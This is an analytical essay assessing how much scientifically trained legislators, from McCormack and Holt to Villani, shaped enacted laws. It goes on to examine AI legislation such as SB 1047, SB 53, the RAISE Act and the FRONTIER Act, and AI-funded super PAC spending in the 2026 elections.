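Despite his training, he made a very bad forecast. During the override debate, he told the House that the country could make 10 million electric vehicles by 1990, and cited two federal energy agencies that projected 10 to 20 million on the streets by 2000. Worldwide production did not reach 10 million a year until 2022.

The fusion act of 1980 followed a similar course. McCormack introduced a bill that January to speed up research on magnetic fusion, which aims to generate power by holding extremely hot gas in magnetic fields until atoms in it fuse. The Department of Energy argued that his plan was too ambitious to be realistic because it required a large engineering test facility by 1987. A panel of experts then recommended a more modest device. The final text, a compromise with a Senate bill by Paul Tsongas, set a 1990 deadline for that device, according to Physics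 Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). The U.S. Congress' *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* (1980) set a goal of a working demonstration plant before the end of the century.

The bill had 159 cosponsors and passed the House by 365 to 7, according to a pro-fusion group's magazine reproduced by Policy Commons (2009). Given that support and a separate Senate bill, Congress would probably have passed some kind of fusion act without McCormack. President Carter thanked him and four senators in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308* (1980).

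Congress then failed to provide the money. It usually authorises a programme in one law and pays for it in another. Specialist committees such as McCormack's write the authorising laws and can set targets, but the appropriations committees decide each year how much to spend. The fusion act called for funding to rise by 25% in each of the next two years and to double within seven. GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) gives the following figures.

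| Fiscal year | Act's target | Actual budget | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 (base year) | – | $394 million | – |
| 1982 | $493 million | $451 million | 8% |
| 1983 | $616 million | $466 million | 24% |

By April 1983 the Energy Department planned to build a single reactor somewhere between the engineering device and the demonstration plant, instead of either one. Funding fell further from 1985. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) reports that the administration asked for only $333 million for fiscal 1987, less than the programme had received in 1981, and that Congress cut the budget by 40% for fiscal 1996.

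McCormack could not push for the funding because he lost his seat in the Republican landslide of November 1980, four weeks after Carter signed the act. It is unclear how much difference he could have made, since the subcommittee he had chaired did not control appropriations. A weakness of the ladder of influence is that it ranks his fusion act as high as a law that worked.

### George Brown, 1963–1971 and 1973–1999

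George E. Brown had a bachelor's degree in industrial physics and joined a city council in 1954, according to the American Physical Society's obituary, *George E. Brown*. A California Democrat, he served 34 years in the House, with a two-year gap after he gave up his seat in 1970 to run for the Senate and lost the primary. He joined the science committee in 1965, according to Physics World's *George Brown, strong supporter of US science, dies*. He chaired it from 1991 to 1995.

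The Los Angeles Times' *George E. Brown Jr., Public Servant* credits Brown with proposing to take lead out of petrol more than 40 years before his death, and with warning early about the ozone layer. These claims are good evidence that he was early, but weak evidence that he influenced policy. The Environmental Protection Agency cut lead in petrol from the 1970s onward under clean air laws that other members had led through Congress, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters on new cars.

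In September 1976 Ford also vetoed Brown's bill to develop car engines that did not run on petroleum. The House voted to override by 293 to 102, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 1257*. That was 74%, close to the 75% for McCormack's electric vehicle bill two weeks earlier. But the Senate fell short of two-thirds, and Brown's bill died. Both sponsors were scientists on the science committee, and their bills covered closely related subjects, so the sponsors' technical knowledge probably doesn't explain why only McCormack's bill survived the Senate.

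Brown's best claim to influence is the moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons. He helped lead the successful drive for it in Congress in the mid-1980s, according to The Scientist's *Rep. Brown*. He and Lawrence Coughlin, a Pennsylvania Republican, sponsored the House amendments. The resulting law took effect in December 1985 and barred tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union conducted none. It stopped tests that the Reagan administration wanted, and the Air Force cancelled the weapon in 1988.

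It is less clear that the ban depended on Brown. Coughlin was a lawyer, and Joe Moakley, a Massachusetts Democrat with no scientific background, had been pressing for limits on space weapons since early in the decade. Brown's motive was not mainly technical either. According to the National Space Society's biography, he voted against every defence spending bill of the Vietnam era. His background in physics probably made him a more convincing critic of the weapon, but he would almost certainly have opposed it anyway.

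As chairman, Brown sponsored the 1992 law that returned Landsat, the government's programme of Earth-observing satellites, to public management after an attempt to commercialise it. *Remembering George E. Brown, Jr* (Finneran, 1999) lists Landsat among his causes. Brown understood the subject well, but the military had also found Landsat images useful in the Gulf War, and the White House had already decided to take the programme back.

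As chairman, Brown lacked the power to protect what he valued most. In 1993 the House voted to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that he supported. Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican on Brown's committee who had no scientific training, helped lead the opposition. Brown also tried to stop appropriators from directing research money to favoured universities without competition. He won a floor vote against a group of such projects in 1992, but the appropriators moved the money to another bill. His proposal for a federal department of science and technology also failed.

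Brown held the chair for only four years. He won re-election in 1994, but The Scientist's *Notebook* reported that he would lose the post because Republicans had taken the House.

Brown is on the fourth rung for the satellite weapons ban, but his admirers would say his main contribution was to how people thought about science policy. The American Institute of Physics' *Reflections on George Brown* (1999) says he challenged traditional thinking about the role of science in society, and singles out the study of American research that he began as chairman. This could be an example of what Carol Weiss called conceptual use. But the evidence comes mostly from tributes written in the months after he died, which are about the weakest kind of evidence.

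### Vern Ehlers, 1993–2011

Ehlers had a doctorate in nuclear physics from Berkeley and taught at Calvin College in Michigan for 16 years. He served on a county board and in both chambers of the state legislature before winning a special election to the US House as a Republican in December 1993. He sat on the science, transportation and education committees and briefly chaired the House Administration Committee, which handles elections and the House's own affairs.

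Ehlers is best known for *Unlocking Our Future*, a 1998 report on national science policy. House Speaker Newt Gingrich wanted a successor to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, which had shaped federal support for research after the Second World War, and the science committee gave the job to Ehlers. His report recommended stable and substantial funding for basic research, a permanent tax credit for company research, better science teaching and better scientific advice for judges. In October 1998 the House adopted a resolution calling the report a framework for future decisions on science.

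The resolution had no legal force, and the report does badly on the tests. Most of its recommendations were already popular. Businesses had wanted a permanent research tax credit since the 1980s, and Congress did not grant one until 2015. The budget of the National Institutes of Health doubled between 1998 and 2003, but members of the appropriations committees had started that campaign before the report came out. In 2002 Congress authorised a doubling of the National Science Foundation's budget, to about $9.8 billion by 2007. The foundation received about $5.9 billion that year, so this target was missed, as the fusion act's had been. The report is good evidence that Ehlers reached the second rung, where party leaders ask a member for advice, but weak evidence that he reached a higher one.

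There is a stronger case that Ehlers's scientific training influenced his less famous work on voting equipment. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, he and James Barcia, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, a role in setting standards for that equipment. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 made NIST's director the chair of a committee that drafts those standards. A physicist would know NIST well and might think of it sooner than other members would, but Ehlers also chaired the subcommittee that oversaw NIST, and anyone in that post would have had reason to suggest it.

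In the same year, Congress enacted Ehlers's bill to clean up contaminated sediment in the Great Lakes. It authorised $50 million a year, though appropriators at first provided only about a fifth of that. It helped that Ehlers sat on the transportation committee, which handles water projects, and represented a district near Lake Michigan. With these two laws, he clearly reached the fourth rung.

He was less successful on education, the subject he knew best from his earlier career. His bill to improve science teaching failed in the House in October 2000. It was considered under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and a teachers' union had objected late that some of the money could reach private schools.

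### Rush Holt, 1999–2015

Holt is the only one of the five who had been a congressional fellow. The American Physical Society sponsored him in 1982, and he later became assistant director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a centre of fusion research. In 1998 he beat a Republican incumbent in New Jersey, and two years later he won re-election by 651 votes. He served mainly on the education, natural resources and intelligence committees.

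Holt's best-known cause was voting machines. Many counties bought touchscreen machines after 2000, some of which kept no paper record that officials could recount. In 2003 he introduced a bill to require one. He was early to the issue, but computer scientists outside Congress, notably David Dill of Stanford, had already begun to campaign on it.

Holt reintroduced the bill in each of the next three Congresses. The 2007 version had more than 200 cosponsors, and Democrats controlled the House by then. The House Administration Committee approved it on a party-line vote, but local election officials objected to its cost and deadlines, and it never reached the floor. In 2008 he proposed a voluntary version that would have reimbursed counties that switched to paper. A majority of the House voted for it, but it failed because it needed two-thirds.

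Ehlers was the senior Republican on that committee and opposed the 2007 bill, so two physicists with a long interest in the security and reliability of voting machines disagreed about what Congress should require. They could learn from physics that software can fail without leaving a trace, but not how much Washington should dictate to counties, or how fast.

Nearly all American voters now use paper ballots or machines that leave a paper record. State laws, local purchases and federal grants brought about this change without Holt's mandate. He may have helped persuade some of those states, but campaigners outside Congress were making the same case, and fears of foreign interference after 2016 gave officials another strong reason to switch.

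Holt's claims on research money are also hard to assess. His office credited him with helping to secure about $22 billion for research in the economic stimulus act of 2009, which would be an extraordinary result for a member with no senior post on the spending committees. Arlen Specter's contribution is better documented. Specter, a lawyer, was one of three Republican senators whose votes the act needed, and he won an amendment that added $6.5 billion for the National Institutes of Health. He could threaten to sink the bill, which gave him leverage that Holt did not get from knowing what research was worth funding.

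He also spent years defending technical advice to Congress and proposed several times to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2011 and 2014, the House rejected his amendments to fund it.

Members spend much of their time on their districts, whatever their training. Physics Today describes a physicist, one of Holt's fellows, working on "Einstein's alley", a project to promote technology companies in New Jersey. Holt worked for years on suicide prevention among military reservists after a soldier from his district killed himself.

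Holt's clearest success in law was on battlefield preservation, which has nothing to do with science. The federal government had helped to preserve Civil War battlefields since the 1990s. Holt, whose district included the site of the Battle of Princeton, wanted to add sites from the Revolutionary War and the War of 1812. The House passed his bill several times before Congress enacted it as part of a defence bill in December 2014, a month before he left office. This puts him on the fourth rung, but he got no further than the third on his signature technical causes.

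Holt ran for the Senate in 2013 and came third in the Democratic primary with about 17% of the vote. After leaving the House, he became chief executive of AAAS, which runs the largest fellowship programme.

### Cédric Villani, 2017–2022

In 2010 Villani won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for work on the equations that describe gases. He joined Emmanuel Macron's new party in 2017 and won a seat in the National Assembly south of Paris with about 69% of the vote. He became deputy head of the parliament's joint office for evaluating science and technology, then its head in 2020.

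Within three months of the election, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Villani to lead a study of artificial intelligence. He and a small team published their report in March 2018. The next day Macron announced a national strategy with €1.5 billion of public money up to 2022.

The government's later decisions matched the report fairly closely. Villani recommended a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, and the government chose four in 2019. He also recommended a supercomputer for researchers, a platform for sharing health data and an ethics committee for digital technology, and all three followed by the end of 2019. Parliament wrote the health data platform into law that July. He also proposed doubling starting salaries for public researchers in the field, but a 2020 research law raised starting pay by much less.

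The close match between the report and the outcome is weaker evidence of Villani's influence than it would normally be, because the government had commissioned the report and Macron announced the money only a day after it appeared. Officials had presumably agreed on much of the plan while Villani was still writing. The previous government had published its own AI strategy in March 2017, so France would probably have had one without him. He probably affected what it contained, particularly the institutes, and his fame helped to attract attention. He reaches the fourth rung because of the health data law, though more as an adviser to ministers than as a legislator.

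Villani had less success on mathematics teaching, although nobody in parliament could match his authority on the subject. He and Charles Torossian, a schools inspector, gave the education minister 21 recommendations in February 2018, and the ministry adopted several on teacher training. The next year the same minister reformed upper secondary schools and made mathematics optional for most pupils in their last two years. The government partly reversed this in 2023.

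Villani's career in the majority ended over the Paris mayoral election. His party chose another candidate in 2019, but he ran anyway, and it expelled him in January 2020 after he refused Macron's request to withdraw. He won about 8% of the vote. In May 2020 he helped to found an ecologist group. Departures to the group left Macron's party one seat short of an absolute majority on its own, though the government still had a majority with its allies.

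Once outside the majority, Villani worked mainly on ecology and animal welfare. In October 2020 he proposed banning several practices, including the use of wild animals in circuses, but opponents used amendments to take up the one day available for debate. A law passed in 2021 included a ban on wild animals in travelling circuses, but its lead sponsor was a vet from Macron's party. In June 2022 Villani ran for re-election with the left-wing alliance and lost by 19 votes to Paul Midy, an engineering graduate from Macron's side.

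### Position, seniority and expertise

The five careers are easier to compare through one result each, taking the enacted provision for which the evidence is best.

| Member | Years in the majority | Best-supported provision | Position at the time | Close to their own research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCormack | 10 of 10 | Electric vehicle research, 1976 | Subcommittee chair | Partly |
| Brown | 30 of 34 | Ban on anti-satellite tests, 1985 | Senior majority member, but not on the armed services committee | No |
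| Ehlers | 12 of 17 | NIST's role in voting standards, 2002 | Subcommittee chair | Partly |
| Holt | 4 of 16 | Battlefield grants, 2014 | Minority member of the relevant committee | No |
| Villani | About 3 of 5 | Health data platform, 2019 | Majority member advising the government | Partly |

Four of the five results came while the member was in the majority, and two came from subcommittee chairs working on issues their subcommittees covered. The most informative comparison is between Ehlers and Holt, both physicists who served for about the same length of time. Ehlers spent three times as long in the majority and got more of his technical proposals into law. Nothing in their records suggests that Holt knew less, though the two also differed in party, district and choice of causes.

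Expertise seems to have mattered most in getting scientists chosen for assignments. Committee leaders gave McCormack the energy task force in his first term, Gingrich chose Ehlers for the science report, and Philippe picked Villani when Villani had been in parliament for less than three months. An ordinary newcomer would be unlikely to get assignments like these. After that, the result depended largely on what the person who gave the assignment wanted to do. Credentials can also be used for show, as Myers and Coffé suspected when British MPs recruited scientists to co-sponsor bills.

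Seniority is harder to separate from the other factors because it brings better committee posts. Brown served 26 years in the House before becoming chairman, and then held the post for four. His most effective amendment came earlier and was to a bill from a committee he did not belong to, so he did not have to rise through one committee to have influence.

None of the five focused their legislative work mainly on the subject they had researched. McCormack came closest, since he had worked at a nuclear site and wrote bills on nuclear safety and waste, but he spent at least as much effort on solar power and electric cars. If any science policy counts as a scientist's own field, all five mostly stayed within it, except perhaps Villani in his last two years. Counting only the subject they researched is more helpful to someone deciding whether years of specialised training will be useful in a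 legislature. These members seem to have used a general ability to read technical claims, which a good engineer or statistician from another field would also have had.

### Scientists who did not become famous

Cases chosen for their fame cannot show how often scientists succeed. Physics Today's 1980 list is a small but better sample, because the magazine compiled it before anyone knew the results. It named six candidates for Congress with at least a master's degree in a physical science or the equivalent. McCormack lost. James Martin, a chemist, and Don Ritter, a metallurgist, kept their seats. Jim Coyne, who ran a chemical company, won a seat and held it for one term. The other two never served in Congress.

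Martin and Ritter had substantial careers, but neither appears often in accounts of scientists in politics. Physics Today credited Martin with a bill to stop the tax authorities from revoking the tax-exempt status of scientific societies, and Ritter with one on comparing the risks involved in regulation. Martin sat on the tax-writing committee and later became governor of North Carolina. A review that included such people would probably find more ordinary legislative work and fewer energy programmes, and it might also find little-known successes that nobody has credited to a scientist.

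Famous cases are also poor evidence of causation, even individually. People remember McCormack for fusion, for example, partly because his name is on the act. A fairer study would list every technically trained member since about 1970, draw a random sample, and match each member in it with a colleague from another profession who had the same party, seniority and committee posts.

House members have recently averaged about 0.4 sponsored laws per Congress. At that rate, a member who served eight Congresses, as Holt did, would expect to sponsor about three. If every member had the same chance of success, only 4% would sponsor none over that time. Real chances are much less equal, so more members than that finish with none. Even so, a member with a single enacted provision after 16 years would be below average, whatever their profession.

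## Technical experts and AI legislation since 2022

Scott Wiener, a lawyer and California state senator, wrote the first major American law on the safety of the most capable AI models. The state enacted it in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed his first attempt. Over roughly the same period, four US House members with some technical training worked on AI but got very little into law, mainly because Congress has passed few AI laws of any kind. Still, Wiener's record suggests that a skilled politician can get technical knowledge from staff, companies and campaign groups.

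### Obernolte and the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the closest to an AI specialist of anyone in Congress. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence from UCLA and ran a video game company before entering politics. In February 2024 party leaders put him in charge of a bipartisan task force of 24 House members, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. Its report that December made 89 recommendations, but the task force had no power to approve bills. This puts Obernolte on the second rung of the ladder of influence, where leaders ask a member for advice.

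Obernolte has had more trouble with preemption, meaning a national standard that overrides state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most of those laws. He supported the ban, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. His understanding of how AI models work didn't help much in a dispute about the powers of the states.

In June 2026 Obernolte tried again with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and former congressional chief of staff. They asked experts and the public to comment on a draft (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Groups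 representing industry, civil society and labour also objected (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

The following month, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill works mainly by requiring very large AI developers to have a written framework for managing catastrophic risks. A private organisation with a federal licence would then judge whether the framework, if properly followed, would reduce those risks enough. King likes this design because the detailed standards could change without a new law.

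The design also meant that the bill's drafters did not have to settle the hardest technical questions themselves. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield had already proposed licensed private regulators for AI in 2019, and in 2025 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator with a doctorate in mathematics, sponsored a similar state bill that stalled. Obernolte did not need his technical training to invent the idea, though it may have helped him choose among such proposals.

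Outsiders seem to have influenced the bill's text between June and July. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill. Peters had reason to praise it as a cosponsor, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, a critic of the bill, also considered it an improvement. The group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects that the bill overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

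The bill is still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unless both chambers act within weeks, the FRONTIER Act will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027.

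### Foster, Lieu and Beyer

Among members who have worked on AI bills, Bill Foster has the training that most closely matches his bill's subject. In May 2025 the former Fermilab physicist helped introduce the House version of the Chip Security Act, whose lead sponsor was Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. The bill would require advanced AI chips to be equipped with a way to verify their location before they are exported, so that officials could detect smuggling to countries such as China.

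One way to do this is for a trusted server to send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away, because the signal travels there and back. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but could not make it look nearer without extracting the chip's secret key.

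Foster had designed chips for physics experiments, so he didn't have to rely on the companies that sell chips to judge whether location checks were feasible. But the bill may not have depended on him, since Senator Tom Cotton, a lawyer, had introduced the Senate version a few days earlier, and think tanks had already published designs for location checks. The bill did not become law in 2025.

Lieu and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, are borderline cases. Lieu has an undergraduate degree in computer science but made his career as a lawyer. Beyer, a former car dealer and ambassador, began a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies. In 2023 Lieu proposed a national commission on AI, and Beyer and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed requiring developers to disclose more about their models. Both bills died at the end of that Congress. Beyer also worked with Obernolte on a bill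 to make permanent a national pool of computing power for researchers. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, but it never got a floor vote. Beyer and Obernolte reintroduced it in 2025.

Lieu and Beyer had slightly more success with nuclear weapons. In 2023 they helped introduce a bill that would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 included a weaker version of their proposal, a statement of policy that AI should not compromise human control over launch decisions. The Pentagon had already adopted a similar policy, so the law probably changed little.

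The Take It Down Act of 2025, the best-known federal AI law of these years, came from members with no technical training. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, both lawyers, led it in the Senate, and María Elvira Salazar, a former television journalist, led it in the House. The harm was easy to explain, and hardly anyone in Congress wanted to defend it.

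### Wiener's two bills in California

Wiener trained at Harvard Law School (Los Angeles Times, 2023). His AI work began with SB 1047, which would have required companies to test the largest models for safety before releasing them. KQED judged him arguably the best-placed legislator in Sacramento to pass such a bill because he had just become chair of the Senate's budget committee. He was also persistent, spending nearly a decade on versions of a bill to allow apartment buildings near public transport before it passed the legislature in 2025 (Mother Jones, 2025).

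State senator Scott Wiener got technical help with SB 1047 from outside groups and his own staff. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means the group proposed the idea and helps the author draft and defend the bill. SB 1047's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research nonprofit, and Encode, a youth-led AI policy group. In Wiener's office, Seve Christian staffed both SB 1047 and its successor, according to Capitol Weekly's *Rising Stars*.

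Companies supplied some of the text too. Anthropic objected to the Frontier Model Division, a state agency that the bill would have created. Wiener told Lawfare in an interview that he was "not wedded" to the agency and was open to Anthropic's amendment. In August 2024, the legislature removed the agency from the bill, along with most of the state's power to sue companies before harm occurred. This is unusually clear evidence that an outside organisation changed a bill's text, though Wiener decided which requests to accept.

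Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. Better technical knowledge might not have prevented the veto, because Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which also defined frontier models by the computing power used in training. The more important difference was probably that SB 53 dropped the requirements for testing and for a shutdown capability, and with them the threat of liability for companies that failed to take reasonable care. It mainly required companies to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

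After the veto, Newsom asked a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to recommend policies. SB 53 enacted the group's recommendations, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office. Wiener made the bill harder for Newsom to reject by building it on advice that Newsom himself had requested. The technical experts who influenced this law most therefore seem to have worked outside the legislature.

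Wiener has a stronger claim to influence than most members discussed in earlier sections. He started before other legislators, tried again after a veto, and got a law passed that industry had resisted in its first form. Newsom might have asked another legislator to carry the working group's proposals, but he would have had less reason to set up the group if SB 1047 had not reached his desk.

### Bores in New York and Fiefia in Utah

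Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, has a master's degree in computer science and previously worked as an engineer at the data company Palantir. He and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, sponsored the RAISE Act, which both chambers passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on major changes before signing it that December. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that she was trying to turn it into SB 53, California's AI law, and later that she had gutted it.

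| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after Hochul's changes | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million annual revenue | Over $500 million annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases |
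| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The computer scientist's law ended up close to the lawyer's. Bores and Gounardes kept the shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which could matter in an emergency, but lost the ban on releasing dangerous models. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs funded mainly by technology investors and executives, had opposed the original bill but accepted the weaker version, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026).

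Bores's training may have helped him catch drafting errors or answer company lobbyists more confidently than another sponsor could have. But a legislator without it could have written a similar bill, because the original RAISE Act closely followed SB 1047's approach, including its focus on catastrophic harm and expensive models. Both men reached the fourth rung of the ladder, which is having a provision enacted.

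Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who used to work at Google, failed to get his 2026 AI bill passed, although his party had large majorities in the legislature. The bill would have made developers of frontier models publish plans for public safety and child protection. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that the White House pressed him to drop it as part of a campaign against state AI laws. Fiefia kept criticising AI super PACs, won his race for the state Senate in June and says he will continue to work on AI there.

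### Who supplied the technical content

Public records rarely show who drafted a particular clause, so the third column below gives the most visible sources of each proposal's technical ideas.

| Proposal | Lead legislator's background | Visible sources of technical ideas | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | AI degree (Obernolte); congressional staff (Trahan) | Earlier proposals for licensed private regulators; comments on the draft | Pending |
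| Chip Security Act, House version | Business (Huizenga); physics (Foster) | Think tanks; possibly Foster himself | Not enacted in 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Law (Wiener) | Outside sponsors, staff, Anthropic's amendments | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Law (Wiener) | The governor's working group, outside sponsors, staff | Enacted |
| RAISE Act | Computer science (Bores) | SB 1047 and SB 53; possibly Bores himself | Enacted in weaker form |
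| Utah transparency bill | Worked at Google (Fiefia) | Similar bills in other states | Failed |

All of these legislators, including those with technical training, had outside ideas to draw on. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy, in which outside groups do free work for legislators who already share their goals. For SB 1047, Wiener needed to understand the subject well enough to tell useful help from self-serving help, but he did not need a degree in it.

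The comparison cannot show that lawyers are better at passing AI laws. Wiener and Bores worked in legislatures with large Democratic majorities, whereas Fiefia faced opposition from a White House held by his own party and Obernolte needed support from both parties in Congress. The comparison also covers only six proposals, and the three state campaigns influenced each other. A fairer test would compare technical and non-technical sponsors of similar bills in the same legislature, and there are now probably enough state AI bills to do this.

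### Parliamentary staff and the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is much broader than any of the American laws, and aides did much of the European Parliament's negotiating on it. Kai Zenner headed the office of Axel Voss, a German conservative who helped negotiate the law for his political group. Zenner became one of the best-known staff experts on AI in Brussels, though he had studied law and politics and learned the technical subject on the job. He made himself useful partly by publishing negotiating documents that outsiders struggled to get.

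Zenner's influence on the AI Act is hard to isolate. The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI through a list of techniques, which included some ordinary statistical methods. The final law defines AI much as the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, does. Voss's group had pushed for the OECD's wording, and Zenner belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, so he plausibly contributed to the change. But companies and several governments also wanted a definition that matched international practice.

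There is better evidence that the European Parliament's team as a whole had influence. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose AI models with voluntary codes. The Parliament's officials left a negotiating meeting early in protest, and the final law kept binding rules, with extra duties for the most capable models. The two members who led the negotiations, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had both trained in law. Their aides Laura Caroli and Dan Nechita handled much of the detailed negotiation.

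The rules for general-purpose models might have survived without these people, since other governments supported the rules and the release of ChatGPT had made them hard to drop. Still, opponents tried to remove the text and failed, which is evidence of influence that a friendly profile cannot provide. The case also suggests that aides can have more influence in Brussels than in most personal offices in Washington, because aides there take part directly in negotiating the final wording.

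### Flynn, Bores and Wiener run for Congress

Supporters of AI safety have also tried to elect members directly. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher on AI governance with a law degree, ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, spent more than $10 million to support him. The money did not make up for his weak local ties, and he lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who won about twice as many votes. Flynn had campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics, so his defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI.

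Bores was a stronger candidate because he already held office in New York City and had a law to campaign on when he entered the 2026 primary to succeed Jerry Nadler in Manhattan. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* describes a nine-candidate race in which he hoped to give his party a clearer message on AI. Leading the Future made him its main target, and the rival Public First network, which has substantial funding from Anthropic, defended him.

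Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, trailing 35% to 39% with 85% of the vote counted (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*). Estimates of the AI money spent on the race differ. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, while *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports about $15 million from Public First. Other donors may account for much of the difference, since the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen had pledged about $3.5 million.

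Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, so the result was not a vote against regulating AI. He also had advantages unrelated to AI, including endorsements from Hochul and from Nadler, his former boss. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him.

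Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash to its attacks lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode wants stricter AI laws, so Calvin had reason to present the attacks as a mistake. The attacks made Bores famous, but Public First also spent millions during the same campaign, and it's impossible to separate the two effects using one race.

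Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco that November, and his opponent conceded the next day, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. Among the people he beat was Saikat Chakrabarti, a software engineer and early employee of the payments company Stripe. Although Wiener was a lawyer, he was by then the candidate with the record on AI. Before the June primary, Chakrabarti had suggested that Wiener would end up beholden to Big Tech, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*.

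Wiener's campaign had more than $3 million in support from Public First Action, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). But he had represented San Francisco in the state Senate since 2016 and was well known there for his work on housing, so he was a serious candidate without that support.

Wiener told Mission Local (2026) during the campaign that he wanted to make his California AI rules national, but he will have much less power in Congress than he had in Sacramento. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, points out that he will be a freshman, whatever his record. He will be in the majority and comes from a highly professional state legislature, but Volden and colleagues found that those advantages are small compared with chairing a committee. Wiener hopes for a seat on a select committee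 on AI if Democrats create one. That would help him get attention, but select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor.

Few, if any, of the prominent candidates in 2026 were AI researchers. The closest was Bores, an engineer who had become a legislator four years earlier.

### What the AI super PACs gained

AI developers and their leading executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Sataua reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. But both groups support some rules, including protections for children online, according to an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

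Sataua's list of competitive general elections includes the following candidates.

| Race | Candidate | AI spending in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million, Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R) | $0.6 million, Leading the Future | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $0.3 million, Leading the Future | Won |
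| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (R) | $0.9 million, Public First | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | $0.3 million, Public First | Won |

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Three of the four Republicans lost and the only Democrat won. In Florida, the Democrat backed by the industry network beat the Republican backed by the safety network, despite having less AI money behind him.

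AI may have contributed to Graham's defeat, since her opponent, Annie Andrews, used the spending against her and called her "Data Center Darline". But Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas that night, and the result doesn't show how much of Andrews's 4.4-point margin came from the nickname.

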